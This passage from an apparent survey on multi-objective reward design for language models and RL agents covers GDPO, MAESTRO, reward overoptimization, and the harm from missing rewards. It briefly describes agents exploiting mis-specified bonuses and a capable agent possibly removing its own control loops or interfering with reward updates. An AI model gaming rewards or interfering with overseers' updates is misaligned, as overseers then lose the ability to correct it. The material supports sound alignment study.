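GRPO penalises an answer exactly as much for being too long as for being wrong. GDPO penalises being too long nearly four times as much as being wrong, because almost all the other answers earned the length reward. With GDPO's normalisation, changing a reward's units no longer changes its influence. But that influence now depends on how the answers in each group vary, so equal weights no longer mean that the objectives matter equally.

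### Results on tools, maths and code

Liu and colleagues first trained models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters to call software tools. They rewarded correct calls and correct format, and repeated each training run five times. On a standard test, the smaller model's average accuracy was 17.9% before training, 30.2% after GRPO and 32.8% after GDPO. Its share of correctly formatted answers was 76.3% after GRPO and 80.7% after GDPO. The larger model's accuracy differed less between the two methods, at 39.2% after GRPO and 40.9% after GDPO. The reward for correctness ranged from −3 to 3 and the reward for format only from 0 to 1, so correctness probably dominated GRPO's total. Giving format more weight might have produced some of the same improvement.

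In the maths experiments, the model earned 1 for a correct answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The results on AIME, a hard American competition, were

| Model | Accuracy before training | GRPO | GDPO | Too long before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
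| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Both methods made the models much less wordy and somewhat less accurate on this test, but GDPO reduced accuracy less. Across all three models and five maths tests, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in 10 of 15 comparisons, less accurate in 4 and tied in 1. It produced fewer overlong answers in all 15, perhaps partly because it puts extra pressure on a reward that nearly every answer earns.

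Liu and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 24,000 programming problems. With rewards for passing tests and for brevity, GDPO passed 1 to 3 percentage points more test cases on all four benchmarks. When they added a third reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong answers.

### Conditions and limits

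Some rewards are much easier to earn than others. In the maths experiments, the models earned nearly all of the length reward within about 100 training steps, while their accuracy fell. Liu and colleagues tried to correct this for the 7-billion-parameter model by lowering the weight on length. Reducing it from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5 hardly changed the share of overlong answers, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. There was the same kind of threshold with the robot that stayed at home through three cuts in its energy penalty.

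Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. The total is then no longer a weighted sum of the two original rewards, because a wrong answer gets no reward for being short. Accuracy on AIME was 55.4% before training, 53.3% after training with GRPO and 57.7% with GDPO. Overlong answers were more common than without the condition, at 29.2% with GRPO and 12.3% with GDPO, but changing the weight now had a steadier effect. The condition also helped GRPO, so part of the benefit comes from a better reward rather than from how the algorithm normalises it.

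Which reward is easy to learn depends on the task. *SAW* (2026) describes a case in which the correctness reward levelled off quickly while the format reward was still improving, and proposes weights that change with the stage of training.

Constrained training adjusts the balance between rewards by a fixed rule. Safe RLHF, which Dai and others introduced in 2023, scores helpfulness and harmlessness separately and changes the balance between them during training, much as other constrained methods raise and lower the penalty λ. This lets a developer set a limit in advance. The maths experiments, by contrast, had no way to set a limit such as at most 5% of answers being too long. The share of overlong answers on AIME ranged from 0.1% to 29.2%, depending on the model, the method and the form of the reward.

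Developers can also build limits into the reward itself. Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *C-MORAL*, trained language models to modify drug molecules. Each molecule had some properties that needed to improve by a set margin and others that had to stay within a set distance of their starting values. A molecule counted as a success only if it met all of these requirements. A 7-billion-parameter model had a success rate of 33.7% before this training, and the results afterwards were

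| How the scores are combined | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 24.2% | 9.5% |
| A rule that penalises the worst property | 39.7% | 37.3% |
| The same rule, with scores rescaled around the limits | 48.9% | 47.0% |

Training with the plain average made the model worse than no training, probably because gains on easy properties made up for broken limits. The GRPO version of the stricter rule uses the geometric mean, so scores of 0.9 and 0.1 combine to 0.3 instead of 0.5. The GDPO version uses a smooth version of the minimum. GDPO already removes differences in units, so units alone can't explain why it did so badly with the plain average. On a second model, GDPO with the full method succeeded 43.4% of the time, against 40.3% for GRPO. The rule for combining the scores therefore mattered far more than the choice between GRPO and GDPO.

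### How a bonus can reverse a ranking

Developers often add a small bonus for intermediate progress, and its coefficient determines when the bonus outweighs the main reward. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that searches an encyclopedia to answer questions. The main reward measures how closely the final answer matches the correct one, and the bonus measures what the searches have found. Both range from 0 to 1 before the bonus is multiplied by its coefficient.

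Suppose one answer scores 0.5 after useless searches, which earn a search reward of 0, and another scores 0.4 after searches that found everything, which earn 1. If the search reward is multiplied by 0.05 and added to the answer score, the totals are 0.5 and 0.45, so the better answer ranks first. With a coefficient of 0.25, the totals are 0.5 and 0.65, and the ranking reverses. This happens whenever the coefficient exceeds 0.1, the difference between the two answer scores.

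Huang and colleagues checked how often this happened in 2,617 pairs of saved answers with different scores. They tried one bonus for finding the required evidence in a logical order, and another for finding any text that contains the correct answer:

| Coefficient | Pairs reversed by the evidence bonus | Pairs reversed by the answer-text bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.19% | 0.38% |
| 0.25 | 0.57% | 1.49% |
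| 0.5 | 0.73% | 2.45% |
| 1 | 1.99% | 3.90% |

Reversals were rare at every setting. More often, a bonus changed the sign of an answer's advantage, which determines whether training encourages or discourages that answer. At a coefficient of 1, the evidence bonus changed the sign of 4.6% of advantages, and the answer-text bonus changed 7.3%. Huang and colleagues chose a coefficient of 0.25, which guarantees that a perfect answer always outranks a completely wrong one. These rates come from saved answers, so they don't show how often reversals would occur after a model had been trained to earn the bonus.

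A small coefficient doesn't limit a bonus's influence when the main scores tie. Suppose all five answers to a question are wrong, but one earns a bonus for finding the evidence. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels the coefficient, so that answer gets an advantage of about 1.8 and the others get −0.45 whether the coefficient is 0.01 or 1. Ties are common on hard questions. In one sample of 768 groups, 332 had tied scores, and the evidence bonus created a difference in 63 of those. The bonus can be useful in such groups, since the model would otherwise learn nothing from them, but it has full influence there even if the developer meant it to be minor.

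GDPO normalises each reward separately within a group of responses, which cancels the size of a bonus wherever the bonus varies within the group. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) used GDPO to train a search model with an answer reward of up to 1 and two bonuses of 0.1. The model earned the bonuses only if its answer was at least partly right. After normalisation, a bonus of 0.1 has almost the same effect as a bonus of 1, so only the separate weights on the normalised rewards can make it less important.

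Huang and colleagues also tested where to apply the bonus. A model rewarded only for its final answers scored 51.3 out of 100 on average over seven sets of questions. Adding a bonus for retrieved evidence to the total reward raised this to 52.6. Crediting the bonus only to the words of the search that found the evidence raised it to 54.3. When they shuffled this credit among searches, the score fell to 52.2, so most of the extra benefit came from rewarding the right action, which a single total for the whole answer can't do.

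### Later work on GDPO

Developers adopted GDPO quickly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows it as a setting in TRL, an open-source library for training language models. *LightningRL* (2026) applies the same kind of normalisation to models that write several words in parallel, and reports fewer pairs of answers with nearly identical advantages. In *Two is better than one* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned partly from a reward for its own confidence. When the researchers added the rewards before normalising them, accuracy peaked early and then declined, because the reward that varied more dominated the total. Normalising each reward separately kept accuracy near its peak throughout training.

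Other comparisons are less favourable. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained programming models on seven rewards, including whether the code runs, passes all its tests and is fast. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on four tests:

| Parameters | Before training | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.84 | 25.96 | 25.95 | 28.05 |
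| 1.5 billion | 32.48 | 35.59 | 35.40 | 36.39 |
| 3 billion | 41.93 | 43.29 | 43.41 | 45.56 |
| 7 billion | 47.64 | 47.28 | 48.88 | 51.49 |

GDPO matched GRPO on the three smaller models and beat it by 1.6 points on the largest. Hu and colleagues' own method, CorrGRPO, did best at every size. It keeps the ordinary total but divides by a number that depends on the correlations between the rewards instead of on the spread of the total. Every answer in a group has the same divisor, so the developer's weights keep their meaning and only the influence of each prompt changes. These results suggest that a method can improve on GRPO without separating the rewards.

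Olaleye and colleagues raise another problem, which is that adding two rewards that nearly always rise and fall together counts what they share twice, just as scoring a car separately on quietness and smoothness counts comfort twice. This happens easily when developers make several rewards depend on a correct answer. The researchers' method transforms the normalised rewards so that they no longer correlate, and then applies the weights.

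The transformation can make a weight negative. With weights of 1 for accuracy and 0.3 for format, the format weight becomes negative when the correlation between the two rewards is above 0.55. At a correlation of 0.98, the accuracy weight is 2.94 and the format weight is −2.01, so a correct answer in the wrong format ranks above a correct answer in the right one. In a maths experiment with nearly identical rewards, the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training. With three rewards for tool use, training reward was 3.8% higher than with GDPO, but accuracy on new questions was slightly lower.

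These experiments don't show that GDPO reliably beats a well-tuned weighted sum. Liu and colleagues come closest in their maths tests, where they tried four weights on length for both methods and found a better balance with GDPO each time. But the tool-use results compare the methods at only one set of weights, and GDPO's normalisation changes the effective weights, so part of the gain could disappear if GRPO's weights were better chosen.

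### Letting the user set the trade-off

Each of these methods produces a model with one fixed trade-off. Users may disagree about how cautious or funny the model should be, and training a separate model for each user is expensive.

In 2023, Ramé and others proposed rewarded soups. The developer trains one copy of a model for each reward, then averages the copies' parameters in the proportions the user wants. If a parameter is 2 in the copy trained for helpfulness and 6 in the copy trained for harmlessness, its average for a user who wants 75% helpfulness and 25% harmlessness is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3. All the copies must start from the same model, and averaging their parameters may not give the best compromise in behaviour. Bone Soups (2025) therefore trains each copy on a mixture of rewards, such as 70% of one and 30% of another, before averaging. Another method, from 2024, mixes the copies'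 predictions for the next word, which requires running every copy for each word.

Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without reinforcement learning. In 2024, Zhou and others extended it to several objectives, but their method still needs a separate model for each trade-off. A 2025 method by Gupta and others needs only one model, because it writes the weights into the prompt. It generates pairs of answers and labels the one with the higher weighted reward as preferred. Only the ranking of the two answers matters, so a change in the weights has no effect unless it changes which answer has the higher reward.

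Preference-conditioned language models work like the preference-conditioned networks for games and robots, and their developers must also choose which preference weights to train on. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, found that no fixed choice worked for every pair of objectives. Training mostly on balanced weights was the best of three options for harmlessness and helpfulness, but the worst for humour and helpfulness, where training near the extremes worked better.

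Their method, MAESTRO, adjusts the choice during training. Each prompt begins with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". At every step, the algorithm:

1. draws weights from its current distribution for 8 prompts and scores the model's answers;
2. shifts the distribution towards the weights for which the answers scored worst;
3. draws new weights for 64 prompts and trains the model on the weighted sum of the rewards.

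When choosing weights in the second step, the method uses each answer's approximate rank within the batch instead of its raw reward, so that a reward with larger numbers doesn't dominate. It also spreads the weight instead of training only on the worst case, which could change abruptly from step to step.

The trained model responds to its instructions. When Lee and colleagues asked which animals one could hunt for fun, it listed some when all the weight was on helpfulness, added advice to check local laws when the weights were equal, and refused to answer when all the weight was on harmlessness. They also trained a model on one pair of objectives and tested it on another by changing only the instruction. Its behaviour varied over a range four to five times as wide as the original model's did with the same instructions.

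For harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, a collection of safety-related prompts, the results over five random seeds were

| Method | Training, in GPU hours | Hypervolume | Average weighted reward | Reward at the worst-served weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 18.53 | 8.79 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.78 | 9.48 | 1.12 | 0.41 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.12 | 6.60 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
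| Panacea | 20.37 | 7.72 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| MAESTRO | 8.95 | 10.59 | 1.32 | 0.76 |

Rewards-in-Context writes target rewards into the prompt, and Panacea builds the reward weights into the network. The average weighted reward is especially informative because it scores each answer by the reward weights the model received. A model whose answers did not depend on these weights could still have a good hypervolume, as the Snake and battle-game experiments showed.

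MAESTRO had less of an advantage on a summarisation task. Its hypervolume was about the same as Bone Soups', and it came third of the five methods on average weighted reward. The two rewards for this task were almost independent, so there was little trade-off to learn. The comparison also wasn't perfectly even, because Lee and colleagues ran Bone Soups without its final extrapolation step and had to rebuild Panacea themselves. All the methods used Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, with answers of at most 128 tokens.

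The most important baseline is an ordinary weighted sum with a new training run for each trade-off. Lee and colleagues did 11 such runs, which took 101.94 GPU hours, and report that MAESTRO matched or exceeded them. In principle, no model can score higher on a weighted sum than the model that maximizes it. If MAESTRO scored higher than the separate runs, either those runs had fallen short of the maximum or MAESTRO had moved further from the starting model, a change that training penalizes. More training or better tuning might therefore have closed the gap.

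The time MAESTRO saves also depends on how many trade-offs the developer needs. One weighted-sum run took about 9.3 hours and MAESTRO took 8.95, so a developer who already knows the right weights would save almost nothing. Covering 11 trade-offs would take 11 weighted-sum runs, and MAESTRO would then save about 93 hours.

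## Faulty and missing rewards

Methods for changing a trade-off help only if the rewards are right. Suppose the mining company trains an agent on the tonnage of its two minerals. The prices it uses as weights may be out of date. The scale for the second mineral may weigh water along with the ore, so the agent gets more reward for digging in wet ground. The mine may also blow dust over a nearby town, and none of the rewards account for the dust.

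Keeping the rewards separate helps most when the prices are wrong. A company that has stored a value for each mineral can change the weights immediately, though the agent may still have to relearn if its behaviour changes a lot. Separate rewards help less when a scale is faulty. The company can see which reward has risen suspiciously and replace that scale, but the agent keeps digging in wet ground until then. Separate rewards don't help with the dust, because neither reward measures it and the agent still ignores it.

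In 2018, Vamplew and others argued that making AI serve human interests is inherently a multi-objective problem. *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* repeats this argument and recommends adding rewards for other objectives to the primary one. For example, a company could protect a nearby town by adding a reward for clean air, but only if it thought to do so.

### A small bonus for the wrong thing

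A reward can be badly wrong even if its weight looks small. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that reaches its real goal through an intermediate state. The goal earns a large reward, but the agent must then wait a long time before trying again.

Suppose an agent earns 100 for reaching a goal and each attempt takes 100 steps, for an average of 1 per step. To encourage progress, the designer adds a bonus of 5 for every step spent in an intermediate state. The bonus is only a twentieth of the main reward, but the agent can collect it a hundred times as often. It can now earn 5 per step by staying in that state forever, so it never reaches the goal.

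If the designer records the two rewards separately, the fault is obvious, because the agent's whole return comes from the bonus. Cutting the weight on the bonus below about 0.2 would fix the problem. But recording the rewards separately doesn't change what the agent does until the designer changes the weight.

### Rewards that stop being useful

Reward models for language are imperfect substitutes for human judgement. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that training hard on a reward model can eventually make answers worse, as judged by a better reward model. With several reward models, each may stop being useful at a different point. Suppose one is reliable up to a score of 5 and another up to 2. A total of 7 could mean that both are at their limits, or that the first is at 7, past its limit, and the second is at 0.

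In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied this by having GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched the real next line, and the other whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. They judged quality by averaging several other automatic measures of wording and variety.

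In one study, training a model on either of two rewards alone first raised quality and then lowered it. The researchers also estimated the pair of reward scores at which quality was highest, and it differed from the scores at which quality peaked in the separate runs. They attribute the difference to the correlation between the rewards. A developer who tests each reward alone may therefore stop training at the wrong point when using both.

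The remedy was to use the best combination as a pair of targets. The model was trained mainly to stay close to the original GPT-2, while the algorithm adjusted each reward's weight during training, as in other constrained methods. In the most successful version, a weight could become negative, so the model lost reward for going above a target.

That version and one that set only minimum scores both produced better answers than ordinary training with fixed weights. The comparison was reasonably fair, because the researchers picked the best fixed weights from ten runs, the same number they used to find the targets. The most successful version was also more stable when training lasted three times as long. Setting the targets 10% too high or too low gave worse results. A version that maximised both rewards while keeping them below upper limits did less well, probably because its training was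 less stable.

This is good evidence that limits can contain the damage from a faulty reward, but finding the right limits requires some trustworthy measure of quality. If that measure is human ratings, they are too expensive to collect for every answer, but a developer might collect them occasionally. Moskovitz and colleagues also developed a search that saved a lot of computation by adjusting the targets during a single run. The experiments covered only one task and two rewards, and no people judged the answers.

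The method doesn't require several rewards. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses a version with a single reward model as a baseline. The protection comes from the target, and separate rewards are useful because each can have its own target.

### When something has no reward

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when rewards cover only some of the things a person values. In its model, the person always prefers more of each thing, but resources are limited. The agent keeps changing the world in ways that increase its reward, which depends on only some of these things.

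Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true utility is the sum of all four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Here is one possible course of events, assuming that no amount can fall below zero:

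| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Agent's score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Early | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system improves things at first, so a short trial would make it look like a success. Later it gives up increasing amounts of diversity and well-being for shrinking gains in revenue and engagement. Between the last two rows, it gives up 2 units to gain 0.14.

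Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles down, everything without a reward ends up at its minimum. The harm depends on how low that minimum is. In the example, rewarding three of the four things would give a final utility of 17.3, which is better than the starting point, so rewarding more of them helps.

The loss can be unlimited if two conditions hold. First, trade-offs must eventually stop being worthwhile, so that moving far enough in any direction is impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one thing without a reward must be able to fall far enough. Suppose revenue and well-being take equal resources, and each extra unit of either is worth half as much as the one before. Shifting 5 units from well-being to revenue might gain 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … ≈ 1.9 but lose 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62. After 10 units, the gain would still be below 2, but the loss would be 2,046.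 If every unit of both were worth the same, the shift would do no harm.

When the conditions hold, the result applies to any set of rewards that leaves out at least one from the full list. It also applies to any smooth formula for combining them in which more of each always raises the score, so another formula of this kind for the two rewards wouldn't protect the community's well-being. But it doesn't cover a reward with a set-point, because that reward stops rising once there is enough.

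### Protecting what the designer forgot

One way to avoid the problem in the model is for the agent to leave unchanged everything that has no reward. Any gain in its score is then a real gain. However, it is hard to build an agent that avoids changing things nobody has listed.

*Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (2021), by Vamplew and others, treats low impact as a separate objective. A potential-based measure assigns a number to each state, then penalises the agent when that number rises and rewards it when the number falls. If the number is a vase's distance in metres from its usual place, moving the vase 2 metres away gives a penalty of 2 and putting it back gives a reward of 2. Without discounting, only the final displacement counts, so the agent can move the vase out of the way as long as it returns it.

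The low impact objective needs a rule other than a weighted sum for combining it with the main task, because in a weighted sum enough progress on the task would outweigh any amount of damage. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) describes the proposal of Vamplew and others as a thresholded ranking that puts safety first.

Someone still has to choose how to measure impact, and a measure that tracks only a vase's position would miss water spilled from it. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) describes early results as promising for some kinds of side effect but finds that important challenges remain.

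An agent can also learn the missing reward after it starts work. In *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, it learns a penalty from human feedback or its own exploration. The main task comes first, but the agent may accept a limited loss on it, called slack, to reduce side effects. For example, a delivery robot could take a short detour to avoid splashing pedestrians. Experiments showed that this approach can reduce side effects. However, the robot may splash some people before it learns the penalty, and the slack may be too small to avoid a serious harm.

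In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other solution, the person keeps updating the agent's rewards, each time rewarding the things that add the most utility for the resources they use. At the start of the table, these are revenue and engagement. By the second row, all four add the same utility for the resources they use and no change can help, so the person should stop the agent.

This guarantees improvement if the agent changes things slowly enough for the person to react, and reduces one thing only to increase another. If the agent might destroy well-being for almost no gain in revenue, switching it off immediately is the only choice that is safe in the worst case. An agent that holds everything else constant while the person updates its rewards can reach the best possible outcome. These guarantees also require that the agent doesn't interfere with the updates.

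### Needs instead of unlimited maximisation

Beren Millidge, one of the researchers who developed reward bases, argues more broadly for changeable rewards in the essay *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*. Animals rarely maximise anything without limit; they eat until they have enough and then turn to something else. An artificial agent whose goals could be satisfied in this way would have less reason to gather resources or power, especially if a wide range of outcomes counted as enough.

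Millidge also sees hunger and thirst as proof that a simple outside system can safely change what a learning agent pursues. The hypothalamus changes an animal's priorities many times a day, and the animal keeps behaving coherently without retraining. Designers might build similar control loops to correct a faulty reward, limit how hard an agent pursues it, or stop the agent from acting when it is too uncertain about what the reward should be.

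The evidence from animals is strongest for changing the weights of existing rewards. The hypothalamus adjusts the importance of needs that evolution has already provided for, but this doesn't show that an agent could safely acquire a reward for something its designers forgot. Natural selection also had a very long time to remove control loops that killed the animals that had them.

Animals do not always accept the control loops that make pleasure fade. Millidge's examples include people with bulimia, who eat and then vomit, and so satisfy some of their hunger signals without absorbing much food. Many people might remove the loops if they could, to get pleasure that never faded, and a capable artificial agent might do the same. According to Millidge, the evidence that such control would work in large systems is speculative.

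### When the control system is wrong

The system that sets the weights can also fail. Suppose an animal's drive for water is the gap between its target level and its current level. If its sensor is stuck reading 4 units below the target, the drive stays at 4 however much the animal drinks. The animal will then drink too much even if its water values are all correct.

Rules that favour the worst-served objective are particularly sensitive to readings that are too low. Suppose the mine's owner can choose between three pits and judges each by its smaller output (the maximin rule). The scale for the second mineral now reads 5 tonnes too low:

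| Pit | True output | Reading | True smaller amount | Smaller reading | Sum of readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | (10, 5) | (10, 0) | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Middle | (7, 7) | (7, 2) | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| South | (3, 10) | (3, 5) | 3 | 3 | 8 |

With correct readings, the owner would pick the middle pit. With the faulty scale, the smaller readings are 0, 2 and 3, so the owner picks the south pit, which is the worst by the owner's standard. If the owner simply added the readings, they would pick the north pit with or without the fault, because the error takes 5 tonnes off every total.

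Maximin is sometimes safer than the sum. If a scale reads too high only in wet ground, an agent that maximizes the sum may go there because of the error, while the error doesn't affect the maximin score as long as the other mineral has the smaller reading. Maximin limits the damage from one reading that is too high, but one that is too low can determine the score by itself. If the scale for the second mineral were stuck at zero, all three pits would tie under maximin.

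### Keeping several quantities in balance

Even complete and accurate rewards don't help if the agent satisfies the easiest one and neglects the rest. Language models trained for both accuracy and brevity, for example, learned to be brief within about 100 steps while their accuracy fell.

Pihlakas tested several agents in small grid worlds with a usable area of 5 by 5 squares. In the simplest task, more food was always better. In others, the agent had to keep its food level, or both food and drink, within a healthy range. Three standard learning algorithms trained for about a million steps in each of 100 trials. GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, learned from a record of its earlier moves, in only one trial per task. The table shows average scores on layouts that changed between episodes, with the best of three network designs for each algorithm (the third algorithm, A2C, did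 no better than PPO on these tasks):

| Task | Random moves | Deep Q-network | PPO | GPT-4o mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited food | 0.85 | 19.88 | 9.46 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food within a range | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.28 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and drink within ranges | −181.76 | −182.10 | −184.48 | −185.50 | 16.12 |

The deep Q-network and GPT-4o mini collected unlimited food about as well as the handwritten rules, but no learner did clearly better than random moves when too much food was harmful. The learners failed with one bounded need as well as with two, so balancing objectives wasn't the only difficulty. These algorithms normally learn from a single number, so the results don't show how an agent with separately learned values would do. Averages can also hide rare failures. Pihlakas sometimes saw a deep Q-network do well in 95% of trials and fail badly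 in the other 5%.

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) removed the grid and gave language models only numbers. Two small models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each had ten runs of 100 steps on every task. At each step, they saw their past actions and a separate reward for each objective, but no total. Pursuing one objective at the expense of the others lost reward, so there was no loophole to exploit.

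Both models mostly succeeded at keeping one bodily level near its target. With two independent levels, they sometimes did well for dozens of steps and then pushed one far too high. In one run, GPT-4o mini consumed more and more of the second resource and ended 10,978 units above a target of 100. Near the end, it was receiving a reward of about 325 per step for consumption and a penalty of about 110,000 for the excess.

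In another task, the models divided 10 units per step between two stores, and each extra unit in a store was worth less than the one before. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with a fairly even split, but from step 11 it put everything into the first store. It finished with 1,076 units in one store and 154 in the other. Its harvests earned about 254, whereas an even final split of the same total would have earned about 337. By the last step, it was also losing 460 per step because of the imbalance. A hint that balance was beneficial improved performance, but some runs still failed.

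Pihlakas and Kuriakose picked these runs to illustrate the failures and don't report how often they occurred overall. Both models are also far behind those of late 2026. Still, the results show that giving a model separate, accurate rewards doesn't guarantee that it will act on all of them. The models read the rewards as text and weren't trained on them, which is very different from learning a value for each reward.

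One possible explanation is that the models copied patterns in their own earlier actions. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suggest that training on weighted sums may teach models to maximise one thing and neglect the rest, and that rewards with diminishing returns might prevent this. Researchers could help settle the question by training two copies of the same model, one with each kind of reward, and giving both the same balance tests.
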